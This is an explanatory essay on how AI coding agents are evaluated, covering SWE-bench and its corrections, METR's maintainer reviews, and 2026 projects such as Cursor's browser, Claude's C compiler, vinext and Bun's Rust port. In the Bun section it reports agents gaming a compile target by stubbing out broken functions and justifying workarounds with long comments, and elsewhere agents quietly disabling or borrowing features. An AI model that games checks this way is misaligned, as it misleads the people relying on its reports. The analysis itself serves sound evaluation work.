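This rule solves the baseline problem from the previous section. Untouched code always fails at least one fail-to-pass test, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. But the rule hides partial progress. A patch that fixes the bug and breaks one old feature scores the same as an empty patch. Jimenez and colleagues sorted the failed patches to see how much progress the rule was hiding, and found that most still failed every fail-to-pass test.

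One of their examples comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from comments in code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` was on, and pointed to the code that seemed to be at fault. The researchers gave this report to SWE-Llama, an open model they had trained for such tasks, along with the full text of the files that the human fix had changed. SWE-Llama edited the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. Someone who tried only the case in the report would probably have thought the bug was fixed. But the patch scored zero because it failed one of the project's tests, which generates the documentation with the setting off.

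The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a simple search chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when it saw the files the human had changed. These models produced a patch in one go, without a harness that let them explore the code. By December 2024, the best agents resolved about 55% of a screened subset of the tasks, and by August 2025 the best models resolved 70–75% of that subset.

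Jimenez and colleagues warned from the start that tests alone cannot show that generated code is reliable. They found that such code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than code written by people.

### Screening the tasks

OpenAI made the first large correction in August 2024. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had found some tests too specific or unrelated to the issue, and many issues too vague to show what a solution should do. OpenAI hired 93 professional developers to check the tests and descriptions, and released 500 tasks they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified.

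Both problems lead mainly to false rejection, as in the Terminal-Bench task that did not specify where to save a script. The screening reduced false rejection, but OpenAI's own audits in 2026 found that many tests that caused it remained. The screening reduced false acceptance less, because even an experienced developer can find it hard to tell whether a set of tests has missed something.

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) looked for false acceptance by reading patches that had passed. They chose the agent then at the top of the leaderboard, which ran GPT-4 in a harness called SWE-agent. It had solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks according to the official results, but only 251 had a full pass in the logs. Three of the researchers compared each of those 251 patches with the human fix.

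| Judgment | Patches | Share of 251 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The issue or its comments contained the solution | 82 | 33% |
| Incorrect | 32 | 13% |
| Incomplete | 37 | 15% |
| Changed different files or functions from the human fix | 9 | 4% |
| Correct, but different from the human fix | 76 | 30% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the human fix | 15 | 6% |

Counting only the 91 patches in the last two rows lowers the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. (The paper also gives 5.49%, which doesn't fit these counts.) Part of that drop comes from excluding 35 patches whose logs did not show a full pass, rather than from weak tests or leaked solutions. Excluding those 35 alone lowers the score to 10.9%.

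The 82 patches with leaked solutions need separate treatment. In one case, a bug report for the mathematics library SymPy included the exact code for the fix. A patch that copies this code may be good, so it isn't a false acceptance, but it is little evidence that the agent could have found the solution by itself. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions that appeared in comments on the issue. Jimenez and colleagues stored such comments as hints and left them out of their experiments, so how many of the 82 solutions an agent sees depends on how the evaluator sets up the run.

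Some of the other judgments seem harsh. A bug can often be fixed in more than one place, so changing a different file than the human fix did is weak evidence of a mistake. For one task in Django, a framework for building websites, Aleithan and colleagues marked a patch as incorrect because it reversed only a dictionary's keys, while the human fix reversed the whole dictionary. But in Python, looping over a reversed dictionary also gives only its keys, in reverse order, so the two patches may well behave the same. Reviewers who use the human fix as their standard can also make false rejections.

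Even so, Aleithan and colleagues' results suggest that OpenAI's screening had not solved the problem. Of the 112 SWE-bench Verified tasks the same agent passed, they found leaked solutions in 37 and judged another 25 patches incorrect or incomplete.

They also built a new set of 548 tasks from issues opened after the models' training data ended, and removed any that contained a solution. They judged only 3 of the GPT-4 agent's patches correct, or 0.55%. The low rate may be partly because the model had never seen these fixes, but the new set also excludes Django, which supplied 37% of the original tasks. Weak tests were still common. Across the four systems they tried, they judged that about two thirds of the patches that passed did not fix the issue.

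### Adding tests and repairing the scorer

Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests automatically. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the human fix and the patches that had passed the original tests. When new tests gave different results for the human fix and the patches, two of the researchers read the patches and decided whether the original tests had missed a fault. Generating the tests cost about $1.60 per task.

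One fault they found was in a patch for seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The patch was supposed to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y, but the project's test only covered data with values missing from both. The patch, written by an agent from IBM, removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the results have different lengths. It passes the original test but raises an error when only x has a missing value, a case that one of the new tests covers.

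At least 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed those tests, but new tests showed that 92 of the patches (16%) were wrong.

They also found a problem in how the scoring program reads test names from a log. When Django printed a test's name on one line and its result on the next, the program sometimes mistook a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for the test's name. These mistakes affected the lists of expected tests for 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Most did not change a result, but correcting them exposed 79 patches that the program had wrongly passed.

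The two corrections together removed 169 passes from the results of 45 agents, an average of fewer than four per agent, or about 0.75 percentage points on a benchmark of 500 tasks. Aleithan and colleagues' results would suggest a much larger number, since they judged 25 of 112 passing patches incorrect or incomplete. The two studies examined different agents and also used different methods. Yu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong only if they could show it with a test or a corrected log, and they could write tests only for tasks that at least one agent had solved. Their count is therefore closer to a minimum, while Aleithan and colleagues probably counted some acceptable patches as wrong.

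An error of less than a point matters for ranking agents, though it hardly affects a rough estimate of how good they have become. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of devlo at 54.2%. Amazon's agent then lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

### Larger tasks and less familiar code

Even with better tests, an evaluator can't tell whether a model has seen the answer before. Aleithan and colleagues report that more than 94% of the original SWE-bench issues predate the models' training cutoffs. Jimenez and colleagues had found little difference for most models between tasks from before and after 2023, but the models solved too few tasks for the comparison to reveal much. One remedy is to keep adding recent issues, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes *SWE-bench-Live*, an automated system that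 does this.

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to address both memorized answers and easy tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. They left out changes that small, and the human fixes in their benchmark average 107 lines across four files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects and are divided into three sets. The public set has 731 tasks that anyone can run. A held-out set of 858 comes from other open-source projects, and Deng and colleagues keep it private so that they can later check whether developers have tuned their agents to the public set. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of startups that sold access to it.

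The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Deng and colleagues argue that this makes companies less likely to train commercial models on the code. This safeguard seems fairly weak, because the code is still public and they don't check what any model was trained on. Private code is better protected. Agents can also find answers they haven't memorized, for example in a project's recorded history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a change to the benchmark's files to prevent this.

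Deng and colleagues also tried to reduce false rejection. They ran each human fix through the tests several times, dropped tasks with inconsistent results, and had people remove tests that were too broad or irrelevant. If the tests call a new function, the task description gives its name, so Deng and colleagues could keep tasks of a kind that Jimenez and colleagues had to discard. Each task also includes a list of requirements that people wrote with the tests in mind.

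These requirements make the scoring fairer, but they also change what it measures. A programmer who gets a vague bug report has to work out what the user wants, while an agent given these requirements has much less to work out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results show how well a model can carry out a detailed specification, not how well it resolves ambiguity.

In the first results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score on the public set, 43.6%, while no model got above 17.8% on the private code. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the private code, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Deng and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how difficult commercial code is. But models may also have seen some of the public projects in training, and these scores can't separate the two explanations.

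### Patches that pass but nobody would merge

All these corrections are about whether a patch works. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into the main code, also care whether the code will be easy to work with afterwards. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two standards in its August 2025 *Research Update*.

METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness on 18 issues from two large, mature projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three came from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests, and METR discarded runs in which it had found the human solution online. On average, 38% of the remaining attempts passed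 all the tests from the human fix, plus or minus 19 points.

METR then picked one attempt per issue at random and had time to review 15 of them by hand. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. The reviewers could refuse a patch for any of five reasons, and this is how often each applied:

| Reason for refusing a patch | Of 4 that passed the tests | Of 11 that failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The core function was missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
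| It lacked adequate tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation was missing or below the project's standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of quality, such as wordy or fragile code | 2 | 7 |

Two of the issues did not call for documentation. None of the 15 patches was fit to merge as submitted, and each had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to get a patch ready. For patches that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the whole job.

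In one case, the agent wrote a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The function worked, and METR considered the human-written tests for it very thorough. But the agent had written redundant checks and had not used an existing function that did part of the job. The reviewers also found problems with the agent's tests, documentation and formatting. They thought fixing all of this would take about 15 minutes.

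The table suggests that the tests were a good guide to whether the core function worked, but not to much else. The sample is very small, though, and the claim that patches can pass the tests and still be unfit to merge rests on four patches. Even if half of all patches that pass were fit to merge, all four in a sample would be unfit one time in 16. METR's own staff reviewed the patches, and the projects' maintainers might have been more lenient or stricter.

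METR listed other limits. Both projects have unusually high standards, and METR had selected issues whose human fixes came with good tests. The agent had one attempt and a simple harness that METR had spent little time tuning. Its prompt included an instruction to run the project's style checks but none to document the new code, so a better prompt might eliminate at least some of these faults.

### What maintainers decided

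In March 2026, METR published a larger study with a better design. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude Sonnet.

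The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to review it as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. If they rejected a patch, they gave the main reason: it didn't do its job, it broke other code, or its code was poor.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They approved only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get a normalized score of 50%. The test score needs no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

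After this adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for the noise in their decisions.

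METR assumed that the maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 such patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, but adjusting the results for this error rate made little difference.

The adjustment for the human patches is less certain because it depends on only 47 of them. If we treat those as a random sample, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. That would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is substantial even at the low end. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

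METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon, the length of task (in working time for a person) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. A much smaller gap in success rates can produce a ratio this large because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If each doubling in length lowered a model's success rate by 9 percentage points, a gap of 24 points would equal 2.7 doublings, or a factor of more than six. The horizons are imprecise because SWE-bench gives task times only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but not about the exact factor.

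It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best available when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The reasons for refusal changed from model to model. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

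METR says that the results do not show a limit on what the agents could do. Each agent had one attempt, with no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch until a maintainer is satisfied. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The study used one benchmark and one harness, and the issues were old. The maintainers did not have their usual automatic checks and may have recognized some of the human patches. The newest model in the study was several months old, and later ones may do better. The results are still evidence against reading a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues unaided.

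### What reviewer disagreement implies

Maintainers approved only 68% of the 47 human patches on a second look, though a maintainer had approved all of them before, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace tests with human judgment. Some refusals may reflect changed standards or the lack of the usual automatic checks. But the maintainers also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, on average, and METR concludes that much of the disagreement is about the last few details. This suggests asking reviewers how close a patch is to being ready, as well as whether they would merge it. About 85% of the human patches got a progress rating of at least 80%, and the agents still scored roughly half as well by that standard as by the tests.

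Normalizing corrects for reviewers who refuse good patches, but not for those who approve bad ones. Let g be the share of an agent's patches that are really acceptable, a the chance that a reviewer approves an acceptable patch, and f the chance that a reviewer approves an unacceptable one. The approval rate is then

m = a·g + f·(1 − g), so g = (m − f) / (a − f).

METR's method sets a to 0.68 and f to zero. With the average approval rate of about 23%, it estimates that 33% of patches are acceptable. If reviewers approved one in ten unacceptable patches, the true figure would be 22%. The maintainers rarely approved patches that had failed the tests, which suggests f is low, but bad patches that pass the tests are probably harder to spot.

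Differences between reviewers can also look like differences between projects. The normalized gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

Having several people review each patch helps only modestly. If each reviewer independently approves a good patch 68% of the time, a majority of three will approve it 76% of the time and a majority of five 81%. If reviewers reject a good patch for a shared reason, such as a new style rule, adding more reviewers won't help. It may be better to spend the same money reviewing more patches, because random disagreement averages out over a large sample. With 95 patches per model and an approval rate of 23%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a difference of less than about 12 points between two models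 could easily be chance. Comparing the models issue by issue would lower that threshold somewhat.

Tests, by contrast, usually give the same verdict on the same patch each time, so they can detect smaller differences between agents. But they also miss the same faults each time, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't correct that. An evaluator can use tests to follow progress from week to week and have people review a random sample of the passing patches to estimate how many are usable. Reviewers should also see some human patches that the project has already accepted, as METR's did, and some patches that pass the tests but contain a known fault, which the evaluator needs to estimate f.

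## Whole programs built by agents and the numbers reported for them, 2026

SWE-bench and its successors measure small changes to programs that people wrote. In the first half of 2026, several companies had agents write or translate whole programs and published figures for the results. The teams chose their own measures and often changed them as the work went on. Cursor counted lines of code for its web browser, Anthropic ran compiler tests, Cloudflare reported interface coverage, and Bun's developers relied on the test suite of the program they were translating.

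### Cursor's browser: a million lines

In January 2026, the coding startup Cursor reported that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser, FastRender. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that it had over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Planning agents divided the work into tasks, hundreds of worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. The post linked to the source code but gave no build or test result for the browser. Lin did say that the code from another experiment, a rewrite of part of Cursor's own product, was passing Cursor's automated checks.

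Even the size was uncertain. According to a Hacker News comment by nindalf, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, claimed more than 3 million lines in thousands of files. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at about 1.6 million lines. The two totals may come from different dates, or one may include borrowed or generated code.

In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, published two days after Lin's post, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. None of the latest 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly either, and embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had seemingly never been able to build. The programmer suggested that a reasonable minimum was a browser that compiles and can display a trivial web page.

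FastRender soon met that standard. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) followed build instructions that Cursor had just added and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, though some buttons had the wrong style and the tab's title was garbled. In a Hacker News thread posted by lumpa, Willison said that the project could always be built and that people had misread its failing automated checks.

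A later account from Cursor, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, may explain the conflict. Lin says the team first required every commit to be correct, but a single typo could then halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. The team therefore let agents commit small errors that other agents would soon fix. The error rate stayed steady, but the shared code was "perhaps rarely completely clean". At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour, so 100 commits could represent as little as six minutes of work, which is too short a period to show that the browser had never compiled. But Cursor hadn't marked a working version, so an outsider who downloaded the latest code could easily get a broken one. Lin now thinks such a system needs a separate branch where an agent regularly repairs a snapshot for release.

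The line count also didn't show how much of the browser the agents had written themselves. Truell had described the rendering engine as built from scratch, with its own system for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. nindalf pointed out that the project used existing libraries to parse HTML and CSS and to run JavaScript. According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), agents had chosen almost all the libraries, and one had added an existing JavaScript engine because other agents hadn't finished the project's own. Another agent had switched JavaScript off while work on the engine continued. The line count therefore includes any code the agents had written for their own JavaScript engine, which web pages could not yet use.

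Whether borrowed libraries count, like the forwarded functions in Wine, depends on what the owner asked for. Lin had told the agents to build a browser from scratch but had not said which parts they had to write themselves. A later run corrected this with an explicit list of forbidden libraries. Code can also be derivative without calling a library. Software Improvement Group, a firm that assesses software quality, quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found in the agents' planning documents that they had used Mozilla's Servo and Google's Chromium as guides.

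A high line count may be a mark against a program. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, called FastRender "incredibly bloated" and said that Servo and Ladybird, two other browser projects, do much more with about a million lines each. embedding-shapes then spent three days directing a single agent to build another browser. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that it displays HTML and CSS with 20,000 lines and no outside Rust libraries, although it relies on the operating system for text and images. By Willison's figures, FastRender was 80 times as long. Nobody has shown that the two browsers can do the same things, so the ratio doesn't measure waste, but it does suggest that a browser's length is a poor guide to what it can do.

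Cursor was mainly studying how to coordinate many agents, and lines and commits are reasonable measures of how much such a system produces. Truell said only that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, described it as buggy and incomplete. Lin told Willison that the agents had compared screenshots of their output with reference images. Cursor could therefore have reported the share of pages that matched closely enough, which would have been a much more informative measure of the browser than the number of lines.

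### Claude's C compiler: from test suites to the Linux kernel

Anthropic's project had a clearer goal, because a compiler can be checked against existing programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in Rust over two weeks. The agents had no internet access, and the work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the torture tests for GCC, the established free C compiler. It can also build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, along with the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom.

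These two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The agents worked on failing tests from these suites, so the 99% score on those visible tests may overstate how the compiler does on a hidden suite. The score is also reported only for "most" suites, so it may be lower on some. Special cases are less help in compiling a real program, since nobody wrote it to test compilers, and to build a program the size of Linux, the compiler must handle a huge amount of code correctly. But a successful build shows only that the program works in the ways someone has tried.

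Carlini moved from tests to real programs as evidence of progress as the compiler improved. At first, many separate tests failed, and each agent could pick a different one to fix. Once the pass rate reached 99%, few failing tests remained, so each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The agents could not divide the work this way when they moved on to the Linux kernel. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Checking whether the kernel starts also gives only a yes or no, which doesn't show how close the compiler is to working.

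Carlini solved both problems by using GCC as a reference compiler. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. If 1 of 1,024 files triggered a fault by itself, halving the remaining files each time would find it in 10 builds. Because each agent began with a different random selection, the agents found different bugs and could fix them in parallel. Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

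Carlini argues that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. He watched what they got wrong and added new tests for those mistakes. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks meant to stop such commits. He also had to limit how long the agents spent testing. A fast option ran only a 1% or 10% sample of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample, so that it could notice when something broke, but the samples differed between agents. If 16 agents each ran an independent 10% sample, together they would run about 81% of the tests.

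The final figures leave out some important limits. To start Linux on an ordinary PC, a compiler must produce a small piece of 16-bit code that fits within 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini says Claude "simply cheats here". The compiler also lacked a reliable assembler and linker, the tools that turn its output into a finished program, so his demonstration used GCC's. Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produces less efficient programs than GCC does with none, and a test of correct output would not detect the difference. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done.

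### vinext: 94% of an interface

Cloudflare's vinext is meant to let developers replace Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, without changing their sites. It provides the same functions and settings as Next.js but builds on a different tool, Vite. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes directing Claude through more than 800 sessions in February 2026, at a cost of about $1,100.

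On the second day, Faulkner measured progress by how many routes (page addresses) in a Next.js demonstration site vinext could display, which was 10 of 11. By the end of the week, he reported that vinext covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface and had more than 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests.

Faulkner does not say which matching rule produced the 94%, so it could refer to anything from names that exist to behaviour that someone has tested. He does say that vinext could not yet generate pages in advance, when a developer builds the site. That may be a small part of the interface, but he admits that someone whose site consists entirely of such pages probably wouldn't benefit much from vinext.

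Cloudflare could perhaps have weighted the coverage by use, since it handles the traffic for many websites. Faulkner's post includes sample output from a tool that uses this traffic data to choose which pages to generate in advance. There, 184 of a shop's 12,847 page addresses receive 90% of the visits. If websites use the functions of Next.js as unevenly, the missing 6% could matter to almost none of them or to nearly all, depending on which functions are missing.

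The 1,700 and 380 are numbers of tests, not pass rates. Some of the tests come from Next.js's own suite, which contains thousands, but Faulkner doesn't say how many he took or what share of the original suite vinext passes. Claude wrote other tests together with the code they check, and Faulkner's routine was to merge the code if the tests passed. An agent that misunderstands how Next.js behaves can write the same mistake into both the code and its test. Faulkner did see code that looked right but didn't match Next.js, and he regularly had to redirect the agent. Running the new tests on Next.js too would help catch such mistakes, because a test that Next.js itself fails is probably wrong.

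Faulkner also reports that vinext built a test site up to 4.4 times as fast as Next.js and sent 57% less code to the browser. An incomplete program may be smaller and faster partly because it does less. He tried to allow for this in the speed comparison by turning off some work that only Next.js does, such as checking types and generating pages in advance. He used a single site with 33 routes and calls the results directional. He describes vinext as experimental, although one customer already used it for a beta version of a US government website.

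### Bun's port: from files to compile errors to tests

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and includes tools for installing, bundling and testing them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work took 11 days, with about 64 agents running at a time, and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

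Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun itself runs, so the same tests worked on both the original and the port. But almost none of them were useful until the port compiled and started, so Sumner used other measures first.

| What Sumner tracked | Reported figures | What success left open |
|---|---|---|
| Zig files to translate | 1,448 | Whether the Rust code compiled |
| Compile errors | About 16,000, then none | Whether Bun started |
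| Crashes in Bun's main commands | No total given | Whether the commands worked correctly |
| Test files with failures | 972, then 23, then none | Faults that the tests miss |

After the agents had translated the files, none of the code worked. The number of compile errors was more informative than the number of files translated, but it could rise when the program improved. Sumner had divided the new version into about 100 components, some of which had circular dependencies. The agents had to remove these first, which revealed the 16,000 errors. Once the code compiled, it still had linking errors, and then it crashed on startup.

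The agents also gamed the compilation measure. Sumner had asked them to get every component to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with stubs. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify other workarounds. Two other agents were already reviewing each change, with access only to the change itself and instructions to find out why it was wrong. Sumner told these reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the stubs and workarounds stopped within a few hours. The rule was easy to add, but an agent can also write a bad workaround without a comment.

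In the two days after the first run on Bun's automated test servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. The full suite has about 4,170 files, so if the first run used nearly all of them, the share that passed rose from about 77% to more than 99%. Clearing the remaining failures on Linux took another day and a half. Windows took longer, and some systems that had passed failed again after later changes. Sumner merged the port on May 14, when the full suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

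He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked by hand that they were running. He also reports that 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 assertions on Linux, and 57,337 tests made 1,007,544 on Windows. Both pass rates were 100%, but the Windows run made 27% fewer assertions. The difference may be legitimate, since some features exist on only one system. Publishing these counts makes it harder to hide skipped tests, particularly if an evaluator compares them with the counts for the old version.

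The agents still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder value in the code that stores long filenames. Bun keeps these in a list made of blocks of memory, and for part of that list an agent had used a block size of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment describing the number as a stand-in for a later phase. This lowered the limit from about 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded it. The tests and the reviewing agents missed the error. A search for stubs would also have missed it, because the function worked correctly until the list was full.

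Another regression appeared only in the release build, the version that users would run. The agent had translated a Zig check into a Rust one that looked almost identical, but Rust removes that kind of check from release builds. The check contained a call that added a file to a list, so the release build no longer added the file.

The test suite also missed bugs. Sumner says that version 1.4.0, the first in Rust, fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, even though the team had run the suite on every commit to the old code. Passing every test showed that the port matched the old version in the behavior the tests covered, which is strong evidence of a faithful translation but weaker evidence of quality. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began feeding huge numbers of generated inputs to Bun's parsers, which led to about 15 proposed changes.

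Sumner gives more direct evidence on memory problems, which the port was supposed to reduce. After bundling the same project 2,000 times in one process, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. An engineer at Prisma, a database company, said the new version coped with leaks and connection failures that had affected the old one. Some risk remains because about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust doesn't enforce all its memory rules. Many of these blocks connect to libraries in C and C++.

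### What happens when agents extend their own code

Unlike Bun and vinext, most software has no existing program whose behaviour it can copy, and its owner keeps asking for new features. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents add features to programs they wrote themselves. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the conversation that produced that code. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, and the agent can't see any of the tests.

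In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints ask it to support JavaScript and C++, find patterns in the structure of code, repair what it finds, and handle three more languages. An agent that starts with Python-specific code will have to rewrite much of it. Orlanski and colleagues always make the agent continue with its own code, because replacing that code with a good reference solution after each checkpoint would remove the consequences of the early mistake.

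They measure two kinds of deterioration. One is verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns for wasteful code. A line that meets both conditions counts once.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complex. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function f has a mass,

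mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines in f),

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has ten simple functions, each with 16 lines and a CC of 3, and one complex function with 36 lines and a CC of 12. Each simple function has a mass of 12 and the complex one has a mass of 72, so erosion is 72/192, or 37.5%. A new feature then requires 64 more lines and 8 more decisions. If the agent adds them all to the complex function, its mass rises to 20 × √100 = 200, and erosion rises to 200/320, or 62.5%. If the agent writes four more simple functions instead, erosion falls to 72/240, or 30%. A line counter would record 64 new lines in both cases.

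Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none completed any problem from beginning to end. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That score includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint. Without those earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed 66.8% on the core tests alone, which cover what the specification states or shows. Across all models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

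Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The code kept growing as fewer checkpoints passed, which is a good reason not to treat growth as progress. GPT 5.2 Codex's code had an average verbosity of 0.50, meaning half of its lines were duplicates or matched a pattern for waste. When Orlanski and colleagues told agents to write cleaner code, the first versions improved, but the code still deteriorated at the same rate. The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

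The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and both measures rose faster in the agents' code. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in verbosity somewhat, because Orlanski and colleagues based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code that agents tend to write, and people may waste lines in ways the patterns don't cover. A checkpoint is also not equivalent to a typical stretch of a human project's history, so the difference in the speed of deterioration is less certain than the deterioration itself.

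Both measures are proxies too. An agent can lower its erosion score by splitting a function with a CC of 12 into two functions below the threshold, even if the split makes the code harder to follow. Some duplication is harmless, and removing it can tie together parts of a program that ought to change separately. A program that does nothing would have excellent scores on both measures, so they are useful alongside hidden tests rather than alone.

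### Reading the record of a few large projects

The most informative facts about these four projects came from people who looked at the code or watched the agents. Readers could not have learned from the totals that an agent had switched off JavaScript in FastRender, that Claude's compiler called GCC to start a PC, or that Bun's agents had replaced broken functions with stubs. This is the main argument for open-world evaluations, in which evaluators give agents a few large, realistic projects and read the logs of their work instead of relying on one total. A log can also show why a project failed, for example because a nearly complete browser lacked one build file, while a pass-or-fail test would record only the failure.

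Large projects also reveal coordination problems that cannot appear in benchmarks where one agent fixes one bug. Cursor's agents left the difficult work to others when they all had equal status, and Carlini's agents overwrote one another's fixes.

But people can seldom read a complete log. The agents that translated Bun wrote about 690 million tokens before the merge. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,500 hours, or 17 working years, to read them. Evaluators therefore have to sample the log or search it with another model, and either method can miss the important part. Cursor used its own product to search the agents' logs for patterns.

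We also can't tell from a few projects how often an agent will succeed. An agent that finishes a compiler once may succeed nine times out of ten or one time in five. Ten more attempts at Carlini's project would cost about $200,000, and ten ports of Bun about $1.65 million. Companies choose which projects to publish and have little reason to describe an expensive failure.

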